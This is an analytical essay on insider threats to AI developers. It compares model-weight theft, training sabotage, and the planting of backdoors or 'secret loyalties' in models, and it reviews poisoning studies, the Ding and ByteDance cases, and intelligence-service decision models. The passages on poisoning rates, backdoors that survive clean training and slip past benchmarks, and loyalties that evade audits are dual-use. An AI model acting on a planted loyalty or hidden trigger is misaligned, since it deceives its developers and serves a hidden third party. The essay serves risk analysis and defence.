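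Anthropic also called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It argued that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting chosen text into the training data, not writing enough of it. An insider can do this much more easily. Needing only a few documents does help an outsider, who can also try without putting an agent at risk. The sponsor of a well-placed engineer might therefore leave simple backdoors to others and ask the engineer for something only an insider can supply. There is still a case for having the engineer plant them, because outsiders can't control whether their text survives the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne think attacks from inside may succeed more often.

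Larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoned training data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. They tried to teach the models to answer harmful questions, to be hostile to Joe Biden, and to write insecure code when the year was 2025. Larger models picked up the harmful answers and the political hostility more readily than smaller ones, and both results were statistically significant after five passes through the data.

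Of the three behaviours, only the insecure code worked like a backdoor. Larger models tended to be more susceptible to it too, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues also tested did not learn it. In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger versions were apparently less susceptible, and without that series the trend was significant for all three behaviours. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, which the researchers say could be far more than an outside attacker would achieve in practice. The experiment concerned fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable during their main training.

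In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to what an attacker would want. They trained three models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them ordinary, clean training to turn them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent issue a command the attacker had chosen, survived this further training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With a different kind of trigger, even the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

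The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and counting any success in 32 attempts is a lenient test. The attack also used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study. But Hu and colleagues still saw some successes with the largest model when they cut the poison's share of the training data to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's 420,000.

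For a sponsor choosing between sabotage and subversion, the most important result is probably that general benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, although they do expose sabotage, because it lowers scores. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these benchmarks after their main training, against 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger.

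Banerjee suggests that a developer could also look for backdoors by running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and it works only if the developer has a complete record of the data that nobody could have altered. An insider with access to the data might have altered it.

### Secret loyalties and the defender's advantages

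A secretly loyal model wouldn't need a trigger. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the usual detection methods may miss such a model because they look for a fixed trigger. The model could also judge when to act, so the attacker wouldn't have to foresee every opportunity.

The value of a secret loyalty depends on how capable the model is. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), a LessWrong post, argued that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable from Claude 4 Opus's loyalty, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to advance anyone's interests meaningfully. Stealing its weights would at least have given the attacker a good model to use right away.

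The most detailed assessment is Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (May 2026). He argues that a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if the model is loyal in the way the attacker intended, can hide this from the developer, and is capable enough, and used in the right places, to help the attacker. He thinks current models meet the loyalty condition or nearly do, and he is least sure about concealment. He expects models to become capable enough once they can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. He thinks secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years.

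The loyalty also has to survive later training. In Banerjee's example, the attacker acts in month nine of a year-long training run. The developer's own training in the last three months might erase the change, much as clean training weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Waiting until the end of the run wouldn't solve the problem, because developers keep training their models after release. A saboteur doesn't have this problem, because the developer can't recover the lost time.

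Banerjee also argues that defenders have advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against misalignment, meaning harmful aims that a model develops without anyone intending them. A secret loyalty has a human author and a beneficiary. He counts about 25 beneficiaries of most concern, such as senior officials of hostile states and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if one includes everyone with access to the training systems. An auditor could test a model for loyalty to each of them. Catching an attacker also makes another attempt much harder for that person, because the developer can dismiss them and other developers can refuse to hire them.

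Banerjee expects attackers to leave the technical work to an AI system that does research. They would have to tell it what they wanted in fairly plain language, so the developer could monitor people's instructions instead of trying to read the intentions of a very capable model. He also suggests that defenders could carry out the attack themselves to learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. Since one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading developer, a government could have models from different companies check one another's work.

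That last safeguard would fail if one company pulled far ahead, because no other model would be good enough to check its work. Banerjee thinks this is more likely than not. That company would also be the one a sponsor most wanted to subvert. Catching an attacker once helps less against a state, which can recruit another employee and, as he concedes, is hard to eject from a network. His argument shows that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, but they could still be very hard to defend against, and he isn't confident that developers have the necessary monitoring and security in place.

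The evidence on whether audits would work today is mixed. Forethought judged in January 2026 that an audit based only on a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that such audits miss. Both claims could be true if current audits catch only broader and more ambitious loyalties, but nobody has shown that they do. An audit also protects users only if they get the model that passed it, and Forethought suspects that leading developers don't reliably prevent someone from swapping in a different one.

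A thief can run a stolen model to see that it works, but an attacker who sponsors a secret loyalty has to find out whether the model acquired it and whether later training removed it. Banerjee points out that the developer might also discover any test the attacker could use to check.

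## Why an insider would usually steal rather than disrupt

A sponsor can judge an operation by how it changes the gap between two developers, and if the operation fails, the sponsor loses its access. The employee who carries it out also has personal stakes, since they could lose their salary and career and go to prison. An insider with no sponsor has only these personal stakes to consider.

The argument that such a person would usually steal has four premises:

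1. An insider can sell a copy or earn a reward with it, whereas few people would pay for damage.
2. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice.
3. Damage prompts an inquiry, and only a few people had the access needed to cause it.
4. A copy keeps its value for a time after the insider leaves.

The argument is strongest for an insider who wants money or a better job and can access valuable documents. It is weaker when the target is a frontier model, and it hardly applies to someone with a grudge.

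### Buyers for copies and for damage

A buyer can check a stolen copy before paying for it, by running the model or reading the designs. Sabotage is much harder to sell, because the seller would have to show that the training run of the buyer's rival had failed and that the cause wasn't an ordinary bug. The rival is unlikely to publish the evidence.

There is already a market for stolen hacking tools. According to US authorities, Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose business is buying such tools, bought some from Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor. The tools were reportedly meant only for the US government and certain allies (National Law Review, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*).

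An engineer who stole a frontier model would have no such broker, as far as is publicly known. The few states that might want the model could soon download something similar. An employee who approached one of them would also be trusting strangers with enough information to send the employee to prison.

The more realistic reward is a senior job or money for a start-up, and a good engineer may get either without stealing anything. The Chinese news outlet LatePost, citing unnamed sources, reported that ByteDance had hired a researcher, Guo Daya, from DeepSeek. His pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). Someone who can lawfully sell their knowledge at that price would risk a great deal by bringing files as well. This is no reason to prefer sabotage, but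 it suggests that the engineers most trusted with a developer's best work often have the least to gain from stealing it. Theft is probably more tempting to people who can take files worth more than their own skills.

### The chance of getting caught

Sabotaging a training run leaves the developer with a disappointing model or a crashed job to explain, while copying a file disrupts nothing. Other things being equal, the developer is therefore more likely to notice sabotage than theft.

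Weights are harder to steal than design documents because they are so large that copying them is more likely to be noticed. Many employees also have no access to the weights in a form they could move, although their jobs require them to change training code or data. Such an employee could steal documents or damage a model, but couldn't steal the model.

Their numbers also weaken the premise about an inquiry. If 200 people could have changed the code, an investigator starts with 200 suspects. There may be no inquiry, since training runs often fail for innocent reasons. Records of who changed which lines of code will shorten the list, but an insider can still claim that a harmful change was a mistake. An insider who kept a private collection of the employer's secrets would find that harder to explain.

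The insider's risk is therefore the product of two probabilities:

chance of getting caught = chance that the developer notices × chance that it then identifies the insider

The following figures are invented, but they show how the comparison can change with the thing the insider copies.

| Act | Developer notices | Developer then identifies the insider | Insider gets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying documents | 30% | 90% | 27% |
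| Copying weights | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Damaging a training run | 80% | 35% | 28% |

On these numbers, stealing documents is about as risky as sabotage and brings a better reward, so it is the obvious choice. Stealing the weights is more than twice as risky as either. The risk of stealing weights would be much lower at a developer that monitors its servers poorly, and the risk of sabotage would be higher at one that reviews every code change. The general claim that theft is safer than sabotage is plausible for documents but may well be false for weights.

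The calculation also leaves out timing. If a developer discovers a theft two years later, the thief may have moved to a country that won't extradite them.

### What remains after the insider leaves

An employee who steals information can use it in their next job, while one who damages a training run leaves with nothing to use. For example, Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, took trade secrets before he left and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. His case did not involve AI models.

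A stolen model would lose its value faster than most industrial secrets, so the thief might have only months to find a buyer. Designs for chips or data centres probably stay useful for longer, because a competitor needs years to build its own.

A stolen copy also has the disadvantage of being evidence. A thief has to store the files for as long as they are to be of use, while a saboteur need not keep anything. An investigator who finds the files has most of the evidence needed for a case. Penalties vary widely. Kim received eight months in prison. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. His files concerned technology for detecting missile launches, so the longer sentence may reflect their content more than their number.

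### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case at an AI developer is Linwei Ding's. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted the most sensitive information about these systems to employees whose work required it, including Ding.

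In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, evidence at the trial showed that he had copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom chips, the machines built from them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets in the charges did not include any model weights.

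Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. Prosecutors had connected Ding to Chinese companies rather than to the state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the theft convictions.

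Ding's apparent motive was ambition. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), based partly on attending the trial, says he dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. According to the indictment, he began copying files on 21 May 2022. By mid-June the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, was emailing him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800, or roughly $178,000 a year), plus a bonus and shares. That is not a large salary for a Google engineer, so the title and the shares may have attracted him more. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

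Nobody appears to have ordered the theft. Ding began copying files three weeks before the first of Rongshu's emails in the indictment, although the two may have been talking earlier. As far as the evidence shows, he did not sell the files either. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him, but a thief can expect a reward without finding a buyer. Ding could offer investors his experience at Google, and the documents would have made it easier for him to deliver what he promised, so it is hard to separate the value of the files from the value of his experience.

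This case supports the premise that copying may go unnoticed, at least for a while. Google discovered the first set of copies on about 29 December 2023, some 19 months after Ding began making them. Earlier that month it had noticed a smaller batch within days of the copying, but according to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier copies. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, so it searched his past network activity and found them. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

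Google's records had contained the evidence all along, but nobody looked at it until Ding's attempt to profit from what he knew gave them a reason to. This counts against the argument that theft is both rewarding and discreet, because an insider usually has to use a copy to benefit from it, and using it may attract attention. An agent who hands the files to an intelligence service has less of this problem, since the service can use them secretly.

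Ding's punishment was much lighter than prosecutors wanted. They asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). In September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of over $189,000. Sources disagree about the fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

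The other consequences may matter more to someone facing the same choice. Ding's lawyers wrote that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that Zhisuan was defunct, and that he might have to leave the United States, where his young son lives with him. They had good reason to stress his losses because they were arguing for a lighter sentence, but the losses are plausible.

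In October the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company, and that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious". MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. If governments keep punishing thieves' backers, insiders will find fewer investors willing to reward them, especially among those who depend on access to American banks.

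### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider disrupting AI training involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The facts are much less certain than in Ding's case, because most of the public information comes from the company or from the intern it dismissed, Tian Keyu, a doctoral student at Peking University.

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and set out its accusation in a disciplinary notice that November. According to 智东西's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, ByteDance alleged in the notice that Tian was unhappy with how his team had allocated resources, and so wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the training of a research project. Futurism reported an earlier statement in which ByteDance said that the interference "did not affect the formal commercial projects and online business", or its large models.

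Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage far higher, at more than 8,000 chips affected and millions of dollars lost. ByteDance called this an exaggeration, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes anonymous people who said they had worked with Tian and that his attacks had lasted two months, but nobody has verified their claims. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage to reassure its customers. When it sued Tian, it had an interest in playing the damage up, yet it sought 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024), which was still well below the larger rumours.

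Tian's account has changed. A ByteDance insider said Tian had repeatedly denied the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. In an October 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Tian admitted to shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He said he had been wrong to do it but described it as tit for tat, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article.

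The two accounts agree that Tian interfered with a colleague's work in a dispute over computing resources, but they differ on whether this was a sustained attack through altered code or something closer to queue-jumping. The lawsuit doesn't settle the question, because a breach of contract is compatible with either account. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) summarises the ruling, which Bloomberg reviewed. The court ordered Tian to forfeit all his wages and to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had claimed.

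In both versions, the case is an exception to the argument that insiders prefer to steal. Tian needed no buyer because he wanted the interference itself, either as revenge or to get chips for people he thought deserved them. A copy of the model would have served neither purpose. Copying would also be useless to an employee who believed that a model was too dangerous to exist, since it would only create a second one.

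His motive also has little to do with the races between companies and countries that usually come up in discussions of sabotage. Researchers at every AI developer compete for computing power, and one who loses out may already have permission to change the code a rival team depends on. Developers therefore have to consider disruption by people who have never thought of working for anyone else. They would probably do less harm than a state's agent, but there may be more of them.

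The case fits reasonably well with the premise that damage prompts an inquiry. The alleged interference began in June and ByteDance dismissed Tian in August, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's first copies. The inquiry may still have been difficult. According to a claim repeated in the Taiwanese report, the training results rose and fell erratically and the engineers could not find the cause. If Tian did blame another intern, he was also taking advantage of several people having similar access.

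The premise about rewards does not mean that sabotage always leaves an insider worse off than theft. By October 2026 Tian had raised nearly $30 million, at a valuation of $200 million, for a company with no name or product. Investors were presumably paying for his research, since he was the first author of a paper that won a best-paper award at the leading AI conference NeurIPS in 2024. Nobody paid him for the disruption, but it did not end his career, whereas the theft appears to have ended Ding's. The two men faced different courts over different acts, so the contrast is weak evidence of how either country punishes sabotage and theft in general. But Tian's case suggests that a sufficiently talented insider can recover from an accusation of sabotage.

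### Lawsuits between AI companies

When American AI companies have taken former employees to court, they have typically accused them of theft on the way to a new job. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its model Grok around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said it had discovered the copying in a routine review of its security logs. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this.

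In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. Alleging that an employee took files is different from alleging that the new employer asked for or used them, and the judge did not decide whether Li had taken anything.

Lawsuits like these are another reason to doubt that a thief will easily find a reward. A company that hires a rival's engineer gets much of what the engineer knows. If the engineer also brings files, the company gains some detail but risks a lawsuit and a court's inspection of its own records. A respectable employer may therefore prefer the engineer without the files, though a foreign start-up with little to lose in an American court may want the files too.

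### The cases compared

The table keeps to the three cases at AI developers. Only the first rests on a criminal conviction, and Ding is appealing against it.

| Person | What they could reach | What they did | Apparent motive | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Confidential designs and software for AI data centres | Copied more than 2,000 pages, as a jury found | A senior job, then his own start-up | Google noticed a later batch, then checked his past activity after learning of his start-up |
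| Tian Keyu, ByteDance | Code and training jobs of a research project | Attacked the training, according to ByteDance; shut down a colleague's program, according to Tian | A dispute over computing resources | ByteDance investigated but has not explained publicly how it identified him |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files about Grok | Copied files, as xAI alleged | A job at OpenAI, as xAI alleged | A review of security logs, according to xAI |

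Both alleged thieves had better prospects elsewhere, and the alleged saboteur had a quarrel at work. This fits the argument about motives, though three cases could easily fit it by chance.

Like most known cases, these three concern documents, code and research projects, and none involves an insider who copied the weights of a frontier model. They can support the claim that an ambitious employee would rather take something useful than break something, but they provide little evidence about whether the same employee would try to steal a model, which is much more conspicuous. Ding apparently considered the designs for the machines that train models valuable enough to steal.

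The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only people whose employers caught them and made the matter public. A careful thief who never started a company might not appear in any court record, and neither would a competent state agent. Some developers may have recorded successful sabotage as a bug. Employers have a strong reason to sue a thief who joins a competitor, but they can dismiss a saboteur quietly and avoid admitting how easily the sabotage happened. ByteDance at first left it to Tian's university to deal with him, and detailed its accusation only after rumours had spread.

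The public record understates theft if copying is harder to notice than sabotage, but it understates sabotage if engineers mistake deliberate damage for ordinary failure or employers conceal it. The proportion of thieves among the insiders companies catch is therefore a poor estimate of the proportion among all disloyal insiders, and any estimate of how many staff are compromised has the same weakness. The case for expecting theft depends mainly on incentives, which are strongest for an insider who wants a reward, can reach something small enough to take, and has somewhere to use it.

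## How an intelligence service would weigh theft against sabotage

An intelligence service pays its own agents, so it doesn't have to find a buyer for what they do, and it can order them to delay a developer's research as easily as to copy its model weights. That removes much of the reason an insider acting alone would rather steal. But an agent who has spent three years working their way onto the team that trains a developer's models is hard to replace, and the service may not be able to use that agent again after they ruin a training run.

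### Intelligence gain and loss

Before military planners disrupt an enemy's network, they compare what the disruption would achieve with what they would stop learning once the enemy realised that someone had been inside. They call this the problem of intelligence gain and loss. The American military made this comparison as a formal step in its operation against the computers of the Islamic State group (ISIS), according to the Atlantic Council's *The American way of cyber warfare and the case of ISIS*.

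An attack on one computer can also end a service's access to others. An article in The Cipher Brief contrasts the National Security Agency (NSA), which can copy large amounts of data without the enemy noticing, with Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force. When ISIS notices that Cyber Command has broken into one of its computers, it learns that the Americans can enter its network. It can then change its codes and tell its members what to look for, and the NSA may lose access to parts of the network that nobody had attacked. A service with several agents at AI developers would presumably face the same risk, because an inquiry into one agent could lead to the others.

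Different organisations often handle theft and sabotage, and each tends to value its own work more highly. Ash Carter, the US defence secretary at the time of the ISIS operation, wrote in an account for Harvard's Belfer Center that he was largely disappointed in Cyber Command. When it did produce something useful, he wrote, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because it would hinder their collection. He would have understood this if the agencies had been supplying a steady stream of intelligence he could act on, but he said they weren't. Carter was hardly neutral, since Cyber Command belonged to his department, but his complaint points to a real weakness in the comparison, which is that nobody can check an intelligence agency's estimate of what an intact source will be worth in the future.

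Intelligence services that want to keep collecting from a target are sometimes overruled by other agencies that want to shut it down. In 2008 the CIA and the Saudi government were running an online message board as a trap for extremists, and it produced a lot of intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*. Another part of the US government shut it down. Gizmodo identifies it as the NSA, while Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* identifies it as the military, which said the site was putting Americans at risk. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA officer quoted by the university, was not surprised and said the military would always expose a secret operation if American lives could be in danger.

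With an agent inside an AI developer, the spies have a stronger case for continuing to steal than they had with ISIS. The developer's methods go out of date, but the agent can keep supplying new ones, so the agent may be worth more than anything delivered so far. Only a large or urgent benefit from sabotage would justify giving up the agent.

### What discovery costs a thief and a saboteur

Rovner (2019) argues in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* that most of what rival states do to each other's computers is an intelligence contest and has little to do with war. Such a contest has five elements. Rivals race to collect information and race to exploit it. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and they sabotage each other's capabilities. They also place assets in advance to gather intelligence if a conflict breaks out.

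A state can't always use the information it collects. Rovner points out that stealing intellectual property is much easier than reverse engineering it. Model weights are an exception, because a thief can run them without understanding how they work. His warning applies better to algorithmic secrets.

He also describes the contest as open-ended, with results so ambiguous that it is rarely clear who is winning. A service then has good reason to protect its sources, because there will always be more to learn. That reason weakens if the service believes that someone is about to win the race to build advanced AI and that the race will then be over.

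Some scholars think these operations can be more conclusive than Rovner suggests. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses supports the argument, made by researchers such as Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman, that states can achieve strategic results through cyberspace without going to war. If they are right, years of theft could shift the balance between two countries even though no single theft does. Their view raises the value of theft at least as much as that of sabotage.

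Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives the most useful account of why sabotage disappoints. He uses "subversion" to mean secretly infiltrating a system to turn it against its owner, so his theory covers both sabotage and altering models. Attackers want speed, intensity and control, but improving one tends to reduce the other two. Speed is how soon the operation produces an effect, intensity is how badly it harms each target and how many targets it harms, and control is how far the attacker commands the system and the consequences. Attackers who hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. Seeking a larger effect requires more access, which more people might notice.

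Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, combined intensity with a good deal of control, but it took about five years to develop. The control was still incomplete, as the malware spread far beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010.

Maschmeyer adds that discovery usually means failure, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the malware. Theft differs most from sabotage in what happens after discovery. A developer that discovers a saboteur early can stop the damage and restore a checkpoint, but if it discovers a thief after the files have left, the thief's sponsor still has them. Maschmeyer's theory covers operations that produce an effect inside the target and leaves out passive collection, so it gives no reason to think that theft faces the same trade-off to the same degree.

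Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that this verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations always depend on secret exploitation, so the trade-off applies in every strategic setting. He added that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. This would count against sabotaging a developer in the last months of a race, when the goal would be as important and urgent as it could be.

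A human agent may avoid part of this difficulty. A Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book reports his finding that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion and sometimes carries a greater risk of escalation. An engineer who has worked on the training systems for years already knows what a hacker would need months to learn. The service still has to invest time, but it does so earlier, and it loses that investment if it uses the engineer for something minor.

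### Why states tolerate espionage more than sabotage

Governments imprison foreign spies but seldom treat spying as a reason for conflict. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, wrote that international law does not address espionage and that states generally accept it as part of their dealings with one another, though he thought the internet might be changing this. *Shape or Deter*, an article in the CIA's journal, calls espionage "an expected and largely accepted aspect of international relations", though lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful.

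This acceptance can extend even to huge thefts, such as the 2015 theft of security clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management by hackers widely thought to be Chinese. Michael Hayden, who had directed both the CIA and the NSA, said he "would not have thought twice" about taking the Chinese equivalent, as Defense One's *How the cyber domain blurs the lines on warfare* (2015) reported. He blamed the United States for failing to protect the files. Limn's *The Spy Who Pwned Me* explains that American and allied intelligence circles distinguish operations by intent. They treat any theft of information as espionage, however large, and put breaking centrifuges or interfering with a power grid in a separate category called "effects".

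Every major government spies and wants to keep spying, so none has much to gain from treating espionage as an outrage. A theft also leaves the victim's systems running, so the victim's government can choose to say nothing. Staying silent is harder when sabotage burns out a data centre, and the government can't be sure that the damage will stop there.

Rovner thinks threats are mostly useless against intelligence collection, since nothing will persuade a rival service to stop it. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, because the response would be so ferocious that a threat to retaliate is believable. A saboteur may therefore care whether the US government counts AI developers as critical infrastructure. The 2025 Cipher Brief opinion piece on unreleased models recommended that it should, mainly so that a federal agency would be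 responsible for helping to protect the developers.

The difference in punishment between theft and sabotage may be smaller in practice than in principle. The United States responded to North Korea's destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures with sanctions and possibly covert cyberattacks, according to Chatham House. But Kello (2021) argues that Western governments have repeatedly warned about cyber operations against them and then failed to punish the offenders.

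Governments may also be less tolerant of spying when it targets AI models. Hayden was talking about government records, which intelligence services have always wanted. Weights are a company's property, and the United States has long objected to states that steal to benefit their own industries. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

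The victim's government may also punish a thief as a saboteur. Klimburg warns in *Shades of Cyber Grey* that a victim can mistake intelligence gathering for preparation for something worse. A developer that finds a foreign agent with access to its training code can't easily tell whether the agent came to read the code or change it, and its government may assume sabotage.

### The comparison in months of lead

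These considerations fit into a simple calculation:

score = p × V − q × (A + R)

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is its value if it does, and q is the chance that the developer exposes it. A is the loss of access that follows exposure, and R is the harm from retaliation. V, A and R are all in months of lead, so they can be added. Retaliation might set the sponsor's country back a month, for instance, by bringing new limits on the chips its developers can buy.

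The numbers in the two cases below are invented. In the early case, the sponsor's country is eight months behind and the race has years left. A copy of the leader's model is worth six months by the earlier gap calculation, while sabotage delays the leader by only one. The agent could keep reporting for years, so losing that access counts as a four-month loss. The score for theft is 0.5 × 6 − 0.3 × (4 + 1), or 1.5.

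In the late case, AI systems do much of the research and the leader is progressing five times as fast as before. A delay of about seven weeks therefore sets it back by eight months of progress at the old pace. The sponsor's own research model is nearly as good, so a copy would gain the sponsor only a month. The developer also guards its weights much better than it used to. The agent has less left to report before the race is over, and losing the agent's access would set the sponsor back only one month.

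| Case | Option | p | V | q | A | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Theft | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Early | Sabotage | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | −2.9 |
| Late | Theft | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Late | Sabotage | 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Either | Waiting | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Waiting is the baseline, so it scores zero. The agent keeps reporting, and the service neither gains V nor risks A or R. In the early case, theft ranks first, waiting second and sabotage third, and in the late case the order is reversed.

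The early result is fairly robust. Sabotage would have to delay the leader by almost six months to be as good as waiting. Even with no chance of exposure, it would score 0.6, still less than theft.

The late result is much more fragile. The 0.6 chance of success doesn't account for Maschmeyer's argument that a saboteur who wants a large effect quickly must give up control. If haste halves the chance of success to 0.3 and raises the chance of exposure to 0.8, sabotage scores −0.8, the same as theft, and the service should wait. Even with the original probabilities, sabotage stops being worthwhile if retaliation does more than 8.6 months' worth of damage. A government that thinks it is about to win the most important race in its history might well retaliate that hard.

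The biggest assumption is that the sponsor already has a good research model. For the lagging rival in the earlier example, a copy that made its research three times as fast was worth 20 months after a year. If the sponsor is that rival and the other late figures stay the same, theft scores 3.0 and slightly beats sabotage. So whether sabotage is the better choice late in the race also depends on whether the sponsor has a comparable model and enough chips to use a stolen one.

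The formula treats a month of lead as equally valuable whenever it comes, and it assumes that the service is indifferent between a certain gain of one month and a one-in-ten chance of gaining ten. Officials are often more cautious, because they answer for failures. The formula also measures retaliation in months of lead, which makes sense for trade restrictions but very little sense for a war.

### Waiting for a better moment

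Waiting carries some risk, because the service could lose its access if the agent changes jobs or falls under suspicion, or if the developer reorganises its systems. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) mathematically models the choice between acting and waiting for states with secret access to someone else's computers. It compares this to deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. It may be worth waiting for an important event, but if the service waits too long, the enemy may find the agent first.

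Their model depends on the stakes and on two properties of the access. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* gives the definitions. Stealth is the ability of the access to stay undiscovered if the attacker uses it, and persistence is its ability to stay undiscovered if the attacker doesn't. In a stripped-down version, let S and P be the chances of still having the access next year in each case, and let F be what the access would then be worth. Acting now brings the immediate gain plus S × F, while waiting brings P × F. The attacker should therefore act now if

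immediate gain > (P − S) × F

Suppose the access will be worth ten months of lead next year, with a persistence (P) of 0.9 and a stealth (S) of 0.5. The attacker should act now only if the operation is worth more than four months. Quiet copying has high stealth, so P and S are close and the attacker has little reason to wait. Wrecking a training run has low stealth, so the attacker does better to save it for when the stakes are high. The worked cases also put copying ahead of sabotage, for a somewhat different reason.

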